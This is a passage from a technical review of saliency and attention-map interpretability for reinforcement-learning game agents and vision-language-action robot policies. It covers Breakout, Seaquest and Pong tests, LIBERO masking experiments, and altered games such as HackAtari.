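In a second experiment, Guo and colleagues changed the training by varying the discount factor γ. At their default of γ = 0.99, a reward 60 steps away counts for 55% of its value, but at γ = 0.9 it counts for 0.2%. In their Seaquest example, the agents with γ = 0.99 and 0.9999 attended to the oxygen bar, while the agent with γ = 0.9 attended to an enemy approaching from the left, as a person would. The agent with γ = 0.9 also scored 15% more than the default agent.

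An agent that gives more weight to the distant future should respond more to its oxygen supply, so the brighter oxygen bar on its map is some evidence that the maps depend on what training rewards. But this agent also scored lower. Guo and colleagues think the bar distracted it from the nearer threat. They don't report how often either agent surfaced, so we can't tell whether this one managed its oxygen well but shot fewer enemies, or never surfaced at all.

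### Recoloured bricks and a second ball

*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Beylier, Selder and colleagues, is the study that comes closest to connecting changes in the map with changes in behaviour. They added up the saliency within each object on the screen to get its share of the agent's "attention", and tracked these shares throughout training. They used the same 50 screens each time, so the edges in the images never changed. They argue that any change in the shares must therefore come from the agent's weights.

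That answers the edge-detector problem well for changes in the shares, but it doesn't make the shares themselves meaningful. In one of their own checks, doubling the size of the ball in Pong raised the ball's share of attention before the agent had learned anything.

Beylier and colleagues mainly used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts from an output and divides it among the units of each layer below, down to the pixels. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) found that LRP maps of a bird still showed its outline after several blocks of the classifier had been randomized. A method this insensitive to a network's weights would be more likely to miss real changes during training than to show false ones. Beylier and colleagues also repeated their main results for the Atari games with gradient and perturbation maps.

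They trained ten agents with each of four algorithms, two actor-critic (A2C and PPO) and two value-based (DQN and its variant QR-DQN). In Breakout, all of them soon paid less attention to the bricks and the score display and more to the ball and paddle, before their game scores noticeably improved. This shift lends some support to Rosynski and colleagues' idea that maps can reveal learning before the rewards do.

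The bricks' share later rose to about 60% in the value-based agents but stayed near 20% in the actor-critic ones. When Beylier and colleagues changed the colour of the bricks, the value-based agents lost almost all their points, while the actor-critic agents played about as well as before. Recolouring the score display and the wall, which covered a similar number of pixels, had no measurable effect on any of the agents.

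They also tested whether changing an agent's attention changed its behaviour, by varying the size of the replay buffer, the store of past moves that value-based agents learn from. DQN agents with a large buffer paid much more attention to the bricks than those with a small one, and they coped worse with the new colours. The effect was weaker in QR-DQN, and there were only three agents for each buffer size. The larger buffer could also have affected attention and the ability to cope with new colours separately.

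These experiments show that the agents' behaviour depended on the bricks, and that the maps gave some warning of this. They don't show what the agents used the bricks for. Beylier and colleagues computed the shares from the last hidden layer, before the network separates actions, and in the actor-critic agents this layer also feeds the value estimate. An agent might use the bricks to decide where to send the ball, or it might use them only to estimate how many points are left and fail because the strange colours disrupted the rest of the network.

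Beylier and colleagues added a second ball to Pong. In one version this ball was worth no points, and in another the agent gained a point for hitting it and lost one for missing it. They gave 20 trained agents from each version 100 trials in which they could reach either ball but not both. The agents mostly went for the ball that had received more attention, which was the original ball in the first version and the second ball in the other. Swapping the balls' colours did not change these preferences.

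One could have predicted most of this from the rewards, without the maps. The version with a worthless second ball is more informative. That ball's share of attention never disappeared during training, and these agents still sometimes chose it in the trials.

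## Attention weights in game agents and robots

Gradient and perturbation maps require extra passes through the network. A network that uses attention already computes its attention weights while producing its output, so researchers can record them and draw them over the screen with almost no extra computation. With game agents, researchers have mostly judged these maps by eye. In recent work on robots, they have gone further by blocking the connections that the weights describe and recording where the arm goes.

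### How attention becomes a map

An attention layer works on tokens, which are lists of numbers that each stand for one part of the input, such as a patch of the screen or a piece of a word. A token that is gathering information produces a query, q. Each token it can read produces a key, k, and a value, v. The layer scores token j by multiplying q and k_j entry by entry and adding up the products. A softmax then turns the scores into weights:

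w_j = exp(q·k_j / √d) / Σ_m exp(q·k_m / √d),

where d is the number of entries in q. The token that asked receives the weighted sum Σ_j w_j v_j.

If each token represents a patch of the screen, each attention weight corresponds to a location, so the weights form a heat map. They are never negative and add up to 1.

An attention weight determines how much of a patch's value goes into the sum, but not how the sum affects the output. In the hypothetical example below, a Seaquest agent uses three patches to estimate the advantage of moving right. The third row gives the amount each patch would add to the advantage if it had all the weight.

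| | Diver | Shark | Open water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Attention weight | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| Effect at full weight | 1 | −6 | 0 |
| Contribution to the advantage | 0.67 | −1.47 | 0 |

The diver is the brightest patch on the attention map, but the shark has more than twice the diver's effect, and the map doesn't show that the shark's effect is negative. The attention weights also have to add up to 1 even when nothing on the screen matters for the choice, as on an empty road in Enduro, where the advantage map could be almost blank.

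To find out what a connection does, a researcher can mask it by setting its score to minus infinity before the softmax. Its weight becomes exactly zero, and the other weights increase so that they still sum to one. In the agent above, masking the shark raises the diver's weight to 0.88 and changes the advantage of moving right from −0.80 to 0.88.

Attention maps are harder to interpret in large networks. These networks have many attention layers, each with several sets of weights called heads, so researchers have to choose which heads to draw or how to average them. Attention also mixes information between tokens. After a few layers, the token for a patch of water may contain information about a shark on the other side of the screen. A bright patch on the map then marks where the network stored the information, which may not be where it came from.

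### One query for each action

The *Action Q-Transformer* is a value-based agent designed to produce a different attention map for each action. Three convolutional layers turn the screen into a 7 by 7 grid of tokens. In the encoder, these 49 tokens attend to one another, and the agent uses the result to estimate the state value. The decoder has one query for each action, or eighteen in Seaquest. The queries first attend to one another. Each then attends to the encoder's tokens, and the agent uses the result to estimate that action's advantage. The agent combines the two estimates as a dueling network does.

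This design avoids two of Grad-CAM's problems with agents. The decoder's maps describe advantages, and the encoder has a separate map for the part of the value that all actions share. The decoder also computes a separate weight for each location, using tokens that include position, so two identical fish can get different highlights.

The researchers show decoder maps for two frames of Seaquest and four of the eighteen actions. In the first frame, attention for moving up and right fell on one fish, and attention for moving down and right fell on a lower fish. They conclude that each action's attention falls on the fish in the direction of travel. However, they describe the two fish as "upper-left" and "lower-left", so only the vertical part of the match is clear. They may mean the left of the screen rather than the left of the submarine, or the wording may be a slip.

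The agent chose to move down and right. In the second frame it chose to move up and left while firing, which the researchers interpret as an attack on the fish marked in the earlier map.

Maps from other games look similar. In Breakout, attention for "left" and "right" fell on the matching side of the paddle. In Boxing, attention for a move to either side fell on that side of the player, and attention for a punch that could score fell strongly on the opponent. Rosynski and colleagues had looked for this kind of relationship in Grad-CAM maps of Seaquest and found none, so these maps are the clearest sign so far that a method can separate actions on an Atari screen. The two results are compatible because they come from different methods and differently built agents.

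### Scores tested, maps observed

The researchers compared the agent's average score over 100 episodes in each of 17 games with that of Rainbow, a DQN that combines several later improvements. The agent's basic version scored below Rainbow in Seaquest. A second version, which spent the first half of its training partly imitating the action values of a trained Rainbow agent, beat Rainbow. The Seaquest maps come from the second version.

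They did not test the maps. They report no count of how often an action's attention falls on a fish in the right direction, no maps from an untrained network, and no experiment in which they removed a fish or masked a weight. They show only four actions in two frames, so they could have unintentionally chosen the clearest examples.

The design also allows a less interesting explanation, that an action's query matches a part of the screen rather than an object in it. As the researchers describe it, the query comes from a learned layer whose only input is the identity of the action, so the query for "up and right" is the same on every screen. Because the tokens carry their position, that query could match tokens from the upper right whatever they show, and its map would then highlight a fish whenever one swam there. The Breakout maps, which mark the two sides of the paddle, would fit this explanation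 as well as the researchers' own. Deleting the fish would test which is right, because a highlight that stayed in place would be marking the direction rather than the fish.

Even if the highlight does follow the fish, the map would not show whether the fish makes the move more or less attractive, because attention weights have no sign. The action values printed under each map help a little, but they include the effect of everything else on the screen. A more direct test would be to mask the fish's tokens for one query and recompute that action's advantage. This could still miss part of the effect, because the encoder has already spread information about the fish to other tokens.

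In Breakout, the maps can be checked without an intervention. Firing has the same effect as doing nothing, so if the maps reflect what actions do, the maps for these two actions should match. The researchers don't say whether they match.

The maps are also coarse. Each token in the grid depends on a region of 36 by 36 pixels, nearly a fifth of the 84 by 84 screen, before the encoder mixes the tokens further. And the method can't explain an already trained agent, because the separate queries have to be part of the network from the start.

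### Robots that attend to one place and reach for another

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a robot policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. Developers usually start with a vision-language model, which has learned to connect text with pictures, and train it further on recordings of robots doing tasks. The policies below learn by imitating these recordings, so they have no estimate of a state's value that could be mistaken for a preference for an action. The question is whether what attention highlights affects where the arm goes.

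Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this question in six VLAs in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*. They used LIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm follows instructions such as "put the alphabet soup in the basket". Each requested object has a fixed position in the training demonstrations, which they call its training place. The researchers recorded where the gripper first closed in each episode and counted a "reach" if it closed on the requested object.

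One test swapped the requested object with another and left the instruction unchanged. Five of the six policies closed the gripper at the object's old place in 796 of 800 episodes and never on the object itself. The sixth, π0.5, went to the old place in 121 of 200 episodes and reached the moved object in 42.

The swap can't show whether the arm was following the familiar scene or the familiar instruction, because both lead to the same place. In a second test, the researchers therefore left the scene alone and asked for a different object in it. OpenVLA-OFT and TurboVLA still went to the place of the scene's original task every time, and SmolVLA did so in 167 of 200 episodes. The three π policies responded to the new request, but went to where the requested object had stood in training. π0.5 did this in 157 of 200 episodes and closed on the requested object in only 2.

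Zhang and colleagues then mapped the attention weight from the tokens of an object's name, such as "wine bottle", to each patch of the main camera image, averaged over all layers and heads. When they moved the bottle, the share of π0.5's attention at the bottle's new place rose from 0% to 30%. The same happened with eight other objects. At most 2% of the attention stayed at the old place, and between 4% and 39% went to the new one.

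They also checked that the attention depended on the name and not just on how conspicuous the object was. Over the nine objects, attention to the moved object was 6.4 times the image average when they named it and 1.3 times when they named a different object in the scene. In the four other policies they measured, attention to the named object was between 0.8 and 1.5 times the average. The Action Q-Transformer's maps had no such control for conspicuousness.

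In most episodes, π0.5 moves the arm to where the object used to be, even though its attention map suggests that it has located the object. Predicting the arm's movement from the map alone would therefore usually give the wrong answer.

### Two routes from the instruction to the arm

There are at least two possible explanations for this. The policy might locate the object but never use the location, or it might use the location but give more weight to something else. The attention map for the object's name looks the same in both cases.

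The instruction can influence π0.5's movements by two routes. In the first, which Zhang and colleagues call the grounding pathway, the image tokens attend to the instruction, and the action tokens, which produce the movements, then attend to the image tokens. This route could provide the current location of the named object. In the second, the action tokens attend to the instruction directly. The researchers masked each route in turn, at every layer and head, while keeping the images and the instruction the same. They also checked that each mask removed what it should. For instance, when the image tokens could not attend to the instruction, shuffling its words did not change those tokens at all.

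If π0.5 never used the location, cutting the route through the image would not change the number of reaches. If the direct route was pulling the arm away, cutting it would increase the number of reaches. The table gives the results for moved objects, with 200 episodes per row. The last column gives the action tokens' attention to the moved object at the start of the episode, relative to the uncut policy.

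| Route the researchers cut | Reaches | First closes at the training place | Completed tasks | Attention to the object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 119 | 15 | 1 |
| Through the image | 0 | 112 | 5 | 0.54 |
| Direct | 64 | 61 | 81 | 1.04 |
| Both | 4 | 86 | 8 | not reported |

The count of reaches is strict because it excludes two of the five tasks. In those two, the moved object stood where other objects stand in training, so the robot might have closed its gripper there out of habit. The researchers still kept these episodes in the total, so only 120 of the 200 episodes could count as reaches, and 64 did, just over half. This is also why the policy could complete 81 tasks with only 64 reaches.

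Cutting the route through the image eliminated every reach, so π0.5 had been using the object's location in the episodes where it succeeded. Cutting the direct route from the instruction more than doubled the number of reaches and roughly halved how often the gripper closed at the training place. The object's location was therefore already affecting the arm, but the instruction's direct influence usually overrode it. A repeat with 250 episodes per condition gave nearly the same results. Reaches fell from 35 to 0 with the image route cut and rose from 35 to 71 with the direct route cut.

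Cutting the direct route hardly changed the action tokens' attention to the object, although the arm then reached the object more than twice as often. Comparing the two attention maps would therefore have given a reader no reason to expect different behaviour. Attention was measured at the start of the episode, when the arm is usually still far away, so it may well have diverged later. However, Zhang and colleagues found that the action tokens attend more to an object the closer the gripper is to it, so a bright object in a later map may only show that the arm has already arrived.

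Masking can also damage a network in ways unrelated to the route being cut. The original scenes, where nothing had moved, provide a partial control. With the direct route cut, the arm still reached the object in 199 of 200 episodes. In the larger run, with the route through the image cut, it did so in 213 of 250. The masked policies could therefore still move and grasp, but these results don't rule out other damage, because in a familiar scene the arm can reach the object by habit alone.

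Those 199 reaches also show that a masking experiment can easily mislead. When the object stands at its training place, both routes lead the arm there, so cutting one has almost no effect. A researcher who tested only familiar scenes would conclude that the direct route is unimportant. SARFA has the same weakness when two knights protect one bishop.

The cuts don't completely separate vision from habit. With both routes cut, 86 of 200 first closes still landed at the training place, so the scene's appearance must also help send the arm there. The direct route also uses instruction tokens that have already attended to the image. All these results come from two policies, π0.5 and its predecessor π0, with one simulated arm.

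### Transferring information between runs

Masking information shows whether a policy needs it. Researchers can test whether the information is enough to redirect a robot's arm by copying it from one situation into another.

Zhang and colleagues did this by having the image tokens and the action tokens attend to different instructions. In the task with the moved soup, the gripper first closed at the soup's training location in 29 of 50 trials when the action tokens attended to the usual instruction. When they attended to the instruction for another object, or to none, that number fell to 9, and the number of trials in which the robot reached the soup rose from 21 to 41. In a task with orange juice, the image tokens attended to no instruction and the action tokens attended to an instruction for a second object. The gripper first closed at that object's training location in all 50 trials, compared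 with 30 when the action tokens attended to no instruction. The direct route from the instruction to the action tokens therefore carries something close to a remembered location for each instruction.

Other groups record a network's internal activity in one run and insert it into another. According to Zhang and colleagues, Swann and colleagues (2026) copied the activity of π0.5's image tokens from a run with a different instruction, which could send the arm to that instruction's target. Chen and colleagues (2026) replaced all the activity that the instruction had influenced before that activity reached the action tokens, and the arm moved toward the other task's object. Both results support the idea that the image tokens carry a usable target location, although Swann and colleagues also found such information in later text tokens.

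### When the map predicts what will help

The masking experiments also led to a method for improving the robot, and its results give the attention map some credit. π0.5 produces its movements by starting from random numbers and correcting them in ten steps. At each step, the network predicts a correction v. Zhang and colleagues compute v again with each route masked. The difference from the original v is the effect of that route, v_g for the route through the image and v_d for the direct one. They then use

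v + a·v_g − b·v_d

in place of v, with a = 5 and b = 1. This strengthens the pull towards the object's present location and removes the direct pull of the instruction. It needs no further training, and nobody has to tell the robot where the object is.

On ten tasks with moved objects, the arm reached the object in 52.6% of episodes, up from 22.0%, and completed 40.8% of tasks, up from 16.6%. Some of these episodes overlapped with those the researchers had used to choose a and b. In the episodes with no overlap, the arm reached the object 42.5% of the time, up from 18.2%. Success on the original tasks fell from 96.7% to 95.2%.

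The gains depended on the attention map. For five objects, the researchers compared the attention each object got under its own name with the most it got under any other object's name. The soup, butter, chocolate pudding and orange juice each got more under their own names, and the method added between 21 and 36 reaches in 50 episodes for each. The BBQ sauce got more attention under another object's name than under its own, and the method added no reaches. The same method gave π0, whose attention does not follow moved objects, only 6 reaches in 500 episodes.

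The attention map distinguished cases in which the policy had located the object from cases in which it had not, a difference that the policies' behaviour did not show. π0 and π0.5 both usually reach for the old place, and π0.5 does so whether the instruction names the soup or the BBQ sauce. Five objects and two policies are a small sample, but the map predicted the result of an intervention, which is a much harder test than looking plausible.

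### Encoded information and control

Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, studied the same kind of failure in four robot policies: two VLAs and two "world-action models", which also learn to predict what the camera will see next. They kept each scene fixed and changed the instruction to name another visible object within reach. In the LIBERO scenes, π0.5 headed for the scene's original object in 86.5% of trials and for the requested one in 13.0%. The other three policies each headed for the original object in more than 96% of trials. On a real robot, π0.5 headed for the original object in 80.8% of trials.

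The policies did use the instructions to some extent. When the researchers replaced the instruction with an unrelated sentence, π0.5's success rate on one set of LIBERO tasks fell from 98.0% to 11.7%. On LIBERO-Object, the set with the moved-object problem, it fell only from 98.2% to 64.9%, so there the scene was often enough for the robot to do the usual task.

They next trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a fact from a network's internal activity. The probes identified the requested object almost perfectly, even though the arm seldom went to it. This is a weak kind of recognition, because the probes used the instruction tokens, which name the object. The result mostly shows that the network retained the word. It doesn't show that the network had found the object in the image. π0.5's attention to moved objects suggests that more directly.

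According to Jiang and colleagues, Grant, Zhao and Wang's *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) reached a similar conclusion using other methods, including injecting activity from one run into another. π0.5's behaviour depended strongly on the images and only weakly on the prompt, although probes could still identify what kind of prompt it had received.

The two studies of π0.5's target selection disagree about where the arm goes when the request changes. In Zhang and colleagues' test, it mostly went to the requested object's training place, and the gripper first closed at the original task's place in only 36 of 200 trials. Jiang and colleagues found that the arm mostly went for the scene's original object. The disagreement may be partly because LIBERO-Object has only two training places. For many requests, the requested object's training place is where the original object now stands,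 so both accounts predict the same movement. Zhang and colleagues deliberately picked five scenes in which the places differ, while Jiang and colleagues used every alternative object in all ten scenes. This probably doesn't explain everything, because the arm almost never went for a third object in Jiang and colleagues' results, where the original and requested objects account for 99.5% of π0.5's trials. The studies also scored different events. Zhang and colleagues scored the gripper's first close, and Jiang and colleagues scored a committed approach.

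They also seem to disagree about attention. Jiang and colleagues show an example in which the instruction changes from tomato sauce to BBQ sauce, but the attention from the target's name stays on the tomato sauce, which the robot then picks up. They present this as evidence that attention can fail to follow the instruction, without claiming that attention plays a causal role. But BBQ sauce is the object whose name, Zhang and colleagues found, did not draw attention to the right place. Across Zhang and colleagues' five scenes with changed requests, the name's attention to the requested object was 4.5 times the image average. The single example may therefore be an exception, and conclusions can depend heavily on which map a paper prints.

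### Similar maps and different dependencies

Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-Trace*, masked attention in π0.5 and in OpenVLA, an older VLA with a different architecture. They blocked connections either while the network was processing the images and instruction, or while it was producing the action. The table gives success rates in percent on LIBERO-Object and LIBERO-10, a set of ten longer tasks. Each figure comes from 200 episodes.

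| Connections the researchers blocked | π0.5, LIBERO-10 | π0.5, Object | OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | OpenVLA, Object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.5 | 99.5 | 58.0 | 74.0 |
| Between image and text | 0.0 | 71.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| From text to action | 39.0 | 98.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| From image to action | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 32.5 |
| Between image and text, and from text to action | 71.5 | 46.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

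π0.5 could not work without direct access to the image, while OpenVLA could not work without direct access to the text. The researchers also measured how well the action tokens' attention overlapped with the objects in the LIBERO-10 tasks. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap was 0.14 for π0.5 and 0.15 for OpenVLA. The two policies depend on the text to very different degrees, and an attention map drawn over the image could not have shown this, since the words are not in the picture.

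Shi and colleagues conclude that language has a limited role when π0.5 produces its actions. Their figures on LIBERO-Object agree with those of Zhang and colleagues, who also found that cutting the direct route makes almost no difference in familiar scenes. But Zhang and colleagues found that this route had a large and harmful effect once the objects had moved. The conclusion therefore holds for the scenes that Shi and colleagues tested, but it should not be generalized to the policy as a whole.

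The words of the instruction may not explain the apparent exception, the drop from 93.5% to 39.0% on LIBERO-10. π0.5's text input also contains a start marker and a newline. When Shi and colleagues hid only the instruction tokens, success fell by 1.3 percentage points, apparently averaged over all four sets of tasks. Most of the drop on the long tasks would then come from hiding the other two tokens, where the network may store information that has little to do with their meaning.

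Blocking the exchange between image and text reduced π0.5's success on LIBERO-10 to zero, yet also blocking the route from text to action brought it back to 71.5% (last row of the table). Text tokens cut off from the image may contain activity unlike anything in training, which then disrupts processing in the action tokens. Whatever the reason, a policy that fails when one connection is blocked doesn't necessarily need the information that connection carried.

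Jiang and colleagues measured the instruction's influence differently. They multiplied each attention weight by the value it carries, which corrects for one fault of raw weights, and added up the results for each type of input. On LIBERO, instruction tokens supplied between 25.6% and 27.9% of what π0.5's action tokens received. The researchers regard this as a weak contribution that helps explain why the robot doesn't follow instructions.

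Zhang and colleagues' results suggest a different reading. The measure counts anything the action tokens take from the image tokens as visual, although some of it originally came from the instruction. A share of the total also doesn't show which way a contribution pushes the action. The instruction's direct contribution may be small, but it was large enough to pull the arm away from the moved object, and the robot did better without it.

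Too little influence from language does not seem to be the whole problem, because strengthening the whole instruction had mixed results. Zhang and colleagues tried this with an existing method that compares the policy's predictions with and without the instruction. It helped with the orange juice, but the robot reached the moved soup only 5 times in 50 episodes, down from 21. The gripper usually closed first on the butter, which now stood where the soup had been in training.

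## Testing claims about behaviour by changing the game

By moving the soup, Zhang and colleagues found where π0.5 actually reaches, which its attention map alone could not have shown. Researchers who make saliency maps of game agents have seldom run such tests. Atrey and colleagues searched 90 papers and found 11 that used saliency maps as evidence about an agent's behaviour. These papers made 46 claims, and in all of them they treated the bright areas as what the agent was focusing on. In 40 (87%), they also explained the agent's behaviour. For example, one paper claimed that an agent in Enduro recognises dawn from the colours of the sky and mountains and prepares for the next race. Only three claims (7%) came with further experimental evidence.

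Two of those three claims came from Annasamy and Sycara (2019). Their maps suggested that a Ms. Pac-Man agent was memorizing positions, so they added a pellet beside a path it had followed in training. The agent went past without eating it. When they inverted a triangular formation of enemy ships in Space Invaders, the agent kept shooting from the left as before and failed to clear them. If either agent had adapted, that would have counted against the claim. The third claim concerned oxygen in Seaquest.

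### A template for testable claims

Atrey and colleagues recommend writing every claim in the same form:

feature X is salient ⟹ the agent has learned representation R, resulting in behaviour B.

In one of the 46 claims, Nikulin and colleagues (2019) say that attention gathers around the oxygen bar in Seaquest as the bar empties, and that the submarine reacts by rising for air. In the template, X is the oxygen bar, R is a representation of how much oxygen is left, and B is rising when little remains. Each part can fail separately. The bar might be bright on the saliency map only in the frames the researchers chose, the network might be responding to something else that changes along with the oxygen, or the submarine might be rising because it has picked up a diver.

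Testing such a claim requires an intervention, which can change either the screen or the game's state. An Atari game keeps its state in memory, including the position of every object, and draws the screen from it. Perturbation maps alter the screen after the game has drawn it, often creating a picture that the game could never produce, such as a blurred shark. The network's response to such a picture may be weak evidence of how the agent plays. If the experimenter changes the game state instead, the game draws the new screen itself. Atrey and colleagues did this with Toybox, a reimplementation of several Atari games with adjustable settings.

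They distinguish three kinds of change. A distortion alters pixels but not the game state, for example by adding noise to the image. A semantics-preserving change alters the game state but keeps the concept under study, as when a tunnel is mirrored but remains a tunnel. A "fat-hand" change unintentionally alters something else that matters. For example, moving the submarine deeper to test the agent's response to depth would also change the submarine's distance from every shark.

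### The tunnel in Breakout

Atrey and colleagues used gradient, perturbation and object saliency maps to test three claims on actor-critic agents trained for 40 million steps. The most familiar was that Breakout agents learn to aim the ball at a tunnel through the bricks. The maps highlighted the tunnel. The researchers reasoned that if the agent had learned to recognise tunnels in general, the highlight should follow the tunnel when they moved it.

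The highlight did not reliably follow the tunnel. It dimmed when the bricks were shifted left and brightened when they were shifted right. Because the paddle was on the right, the researchers also tried moving the ball and paddle to the far left, but the pattern still wasn't symmetrical. Mirroring the bricks, with or without the ball and paddle, didn't preserve the pattern either. The researchers conclude that the highlight depended heavily on location.

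This counts against the claim that the agent aims at tunnels wherever they are. It doesn't show that the map was wrong, because the agent's skill may depend on location. The DQN that Zahavy and colleagues studied, for example, dug its tunnel on the left side of the screen. An agent that has only used a tunnel on one side may not have learned to use one on the other. A map that fades when the tunnel moves would then be accurate, and the mistake would be inferring a general skill from one tunnel.

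To tell these cases apart, the experimenter has to record where the ball goes as well as how the map changes. Atrey and colleagues report only the maps for this experiment.

| | The agent still aims at the moved tunnel | The agent no longer aims at it |
|---|---|---|
| The highlight follows the tunnel | Supports a general skill | The network responds to the tunnel, but this doesn't control its aim |
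| The highlight stays behind or fades | The map misses something the agent uses | The map may be accurate, and the general claim is false |

Their results rule out the top row for some positions of the tunnel, but can't decide between the two cells in the bottom row.

### The score in Amidar

In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the player moves through a network of passages while avoiding enemies. The maps almost always marked the player's character and, more surprisingly, often marked the score display just as strongly. One possible explanation was that the agent used the score to track its place in a memorized route.

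Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed score in four ways and followed the first 1,000 steps of play, averaging over 50 samples. They reset the score to 0 every 5 to 20 steps, replaced it with a random number at similar intervals, fixed it for the whole game, or started it at 3,000 and counted down. The agents earned less reward to varying degrees, usually because they died early, but the score's saliency stayed close to its normal pattern. The table gives the correlation over time between the change in reward and the change in object saliency.

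| Change to the displayed score | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Reset to 0 at intervals | 0.274 |
| Random number at intervals | 0.142 |
| Counted down from 3,000 | 0.119 |
| Fixed for the whole game | 0.041 |

Even the largest of these correlations accounts for only about 7.5% of the variation. The paper's text describes all but one as statistically insignificant, but its table lists very small p-values for three of the four. This discrepancy hardly matters, because with 1,000 steps even a weak correlation can be significant, and neighbouring steps of a game are not independent. Part of the correlation may also come from how the researchers handled deaths. When an agent died, they set its saliency to zero and carried its last reward forward, so an early death lowered both.

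Atrey and colleagues conclude that one cannot determine the agent's behaviour from the maps. They are right, but the experiment also supports part of what the maps suggested. The score display was bright on the map, and changing it harmed the agent's play, so the agent did depend on it. The map did not show how the agent used the display. The memorized route is still a plausible explanation, but a strange number, such as 3,000 at the start of a game, may instead have disrupted the network in some other way.

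Total reward is also too coarse to settle the question. An agent could take a completely different route and earn the same reward, and a single wrong turn could end a game that had otherwise gone as before. Once two games diverge, the agent faces different enemies in different places, so later differences in reward are hard to attribute to the displayed score. A finer test would be to take many saved states, change only the displayed score in each, and count how often the agent's preferred action changes.

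### The enemies in Amidar

Enemies close to the player seemed brighter on the maps, which suggested that the agent had learned to notice nearby enemies and avoid them. Atrey and colleagues measured the distance and brightness of all five enemies over 1,000 frames of normal play. They then moved enemies that were bright on the maps closer to the player or farther away. The claim predicts a negative correlation between distance and brightness, meaning that closer enemies are brighter.

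| Enemy | Object saliency, normal play | Object saliency, moved enemies | Blurring, normal play | Blurring, moved enemies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.036 | −0.001 | −0.204 | −0.126 |
| 2 | −0.298 | 0.039 | −0.191 | 0.132 |
| 3 | 0.119 | −0.022 | −0.283 | −0.008 |
| 4 | −0.275 | −0.028 | −0.320 | 0.003 |
| 5 | 0.047 | −0.063 | −0.217 | 0.032 |

The value of −0.298 is probably a misprint for about −0.030, which would fit the p-value of 0.35 printed beside it.

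Atrey and colleagues say they found no correlation for any kind of map, but their figures for blurring don't support this. In normal play, all five enemies were somewhat brighter when they were closer. When the researchers moved the enemies, the relationship disappeared for all except enemy 1, where it was weak. The figures are therefore a stronger argument for interventions than the one in the paper, because someone who only watched the game would probably have taken the modest correlations, all in the expected direction, as confirmation.

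This experiment didn't measure avoidance either, because an agent might turn away from every approaching enemy while its saliency map stayed equally bright however far away the enemy was. Distance across the screen may also be the wrong measure, since an enemy in the next passage can be close to the player but several turns away. Putting an enemy in the player's path and recording whether the agent turns back would test avoidance directly.

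Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to explore, not to explain. Their experiments support this advice, but not quite the stronger statement that the maps can't be trusted to reflect causal relationships between concepts and behaviour. Two of the three experiments compared maps only with other maps or with distances, and in the third the bright feature did affect play.

### What Pong agents follow

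In Pong, altering the game exposed a habit that had looked sensible in the saliency maps. The opponent's paddle follows the ball with a small delay, so their vertical positions are over 99% correlated. An agent can therefore place its own paddle well by watching either one.

In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) studied agents that choose their moves with a readable decision tree. These agents receive a list of objects, with their positions and the distances between them, instead of pixels. In the Pong example, they found that the tree based its choice on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball.

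The researchers then tested ordinary agents with convolutional networks, whose maps marked the ball and both paddles. When the researchers made the opponent's paddle invisible but left it playing, these agents did no better than random ones. The agents with decision trees failed in the same way. New agents trained after the researchers removed the opponent from the list of objects could play both versions of the game.

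Hiding the opponent is a weak test by itself, because the agents had never seen a screen with only one paddle and might have failed for that reason. A second version, Lazy Enemy, keeps the opponent's paddle visible but freezes it from when it returns the ball until the agent hits the ball back. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) gives the scores for this version. Pong scores can range from −21 to 21.

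| Player | Original Pong | Lazy Enemy |
|---|---|---|
| PPO agent trained on the original | 16.0 | −12.6 |
| PPO agent trained on Lazy Enemy | not reported | 18.1 |
| People | −13.7 | −12.2 |
| Random agent | not reported | −20.1 |

Every object looks the same as before, and agents trained on this version play it very well, so neither unfamiliar images nor a harder game explains the drop. The original agent still did better than a random one, so it may use the ball to some extent. A more direct test would put the ball and the opponent's paddle at different heights and record which one the agent's paddle moves towards.

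The maps of these agents may have been right, since they marked the opponent's paddle and the agents did depend on it. But a person who knows Pong sees the ball and both paddles highlighted and assumes that the agent uses them as a person would, watching the ball to return it and the opponent to get the ball past it.

Greydanus and colleagues drew a different conclusion from their Pong map, which highlighted little except the agent's own paddle as the ball approached. Their agent beat the built-in opponent in over 95% of games, often with a shot that the opponent couldn't return, and they inferred that it had overfitted to this opponent. The later tests make overfitting in Pong agents more believable. But they suggest that the agents relied on the opponent's paddle, which was dark on this map, so either the two groups' agents played differently or the map missed something important. Running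 Greydanus and colleagues' agent in Lazy Enemy would help to decide between these explanations.

### When a lower score is evidence

Lazy Enemy is one of many altered games in HackAtari. The collection had grown to more than 224 variations of 33 games when Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) described it in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*. The code of the original games isn't public, so the researchers overwrite the game's memory while it runs. In Pong, they keep resetting the opponent's paddle to its previous height while the ball is moving towards the agent.

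Most of the variations make the game easier, or at least no harder for people. This matters because a lower score in a harder game might only reflect the difficulty. To check how hard the variations were for people, Blüml and colleagues recruited 128 participants. Each practised one game, played it for 15 minutes, and then played a variation for another 15. People adapted much better than the agents. Across about 30 variations of 17 games, every type of agent lost a substantial part of its score. The agents with decision trees lost least, about 20%. IMPALA, a type with a larger network, still scored above expert humans on average.

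A lower score after a change shows that the agent's performance depended on something in the original game, but not always that the agent was using a shortcut. In Kangaroo, the player is supposed to climb to a captured joey, but punching monkeys earns more points. When Delfosse and colleagues removed the monkeys and the falling coconuts in *HackAtari*, the average score of a PPO agent fell from 1,838 to 0, while people's scores rose from 2,344 to 12,200. The agent had evidently not learned to reach the joey. But the change also removed its main source of points, so the score can't show whether other skills, such as climbing, still worked. Agents trained from the start without the monkeys also scored 0.

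The decision trees revealed the habit in Pong before the altered games confirmed it, so Blüml and colleagues go too far when they say that altering the environment is the only way to expose such shortcuts explicitly. An agent that consists of one large network, though, has no decision tree to inspect.
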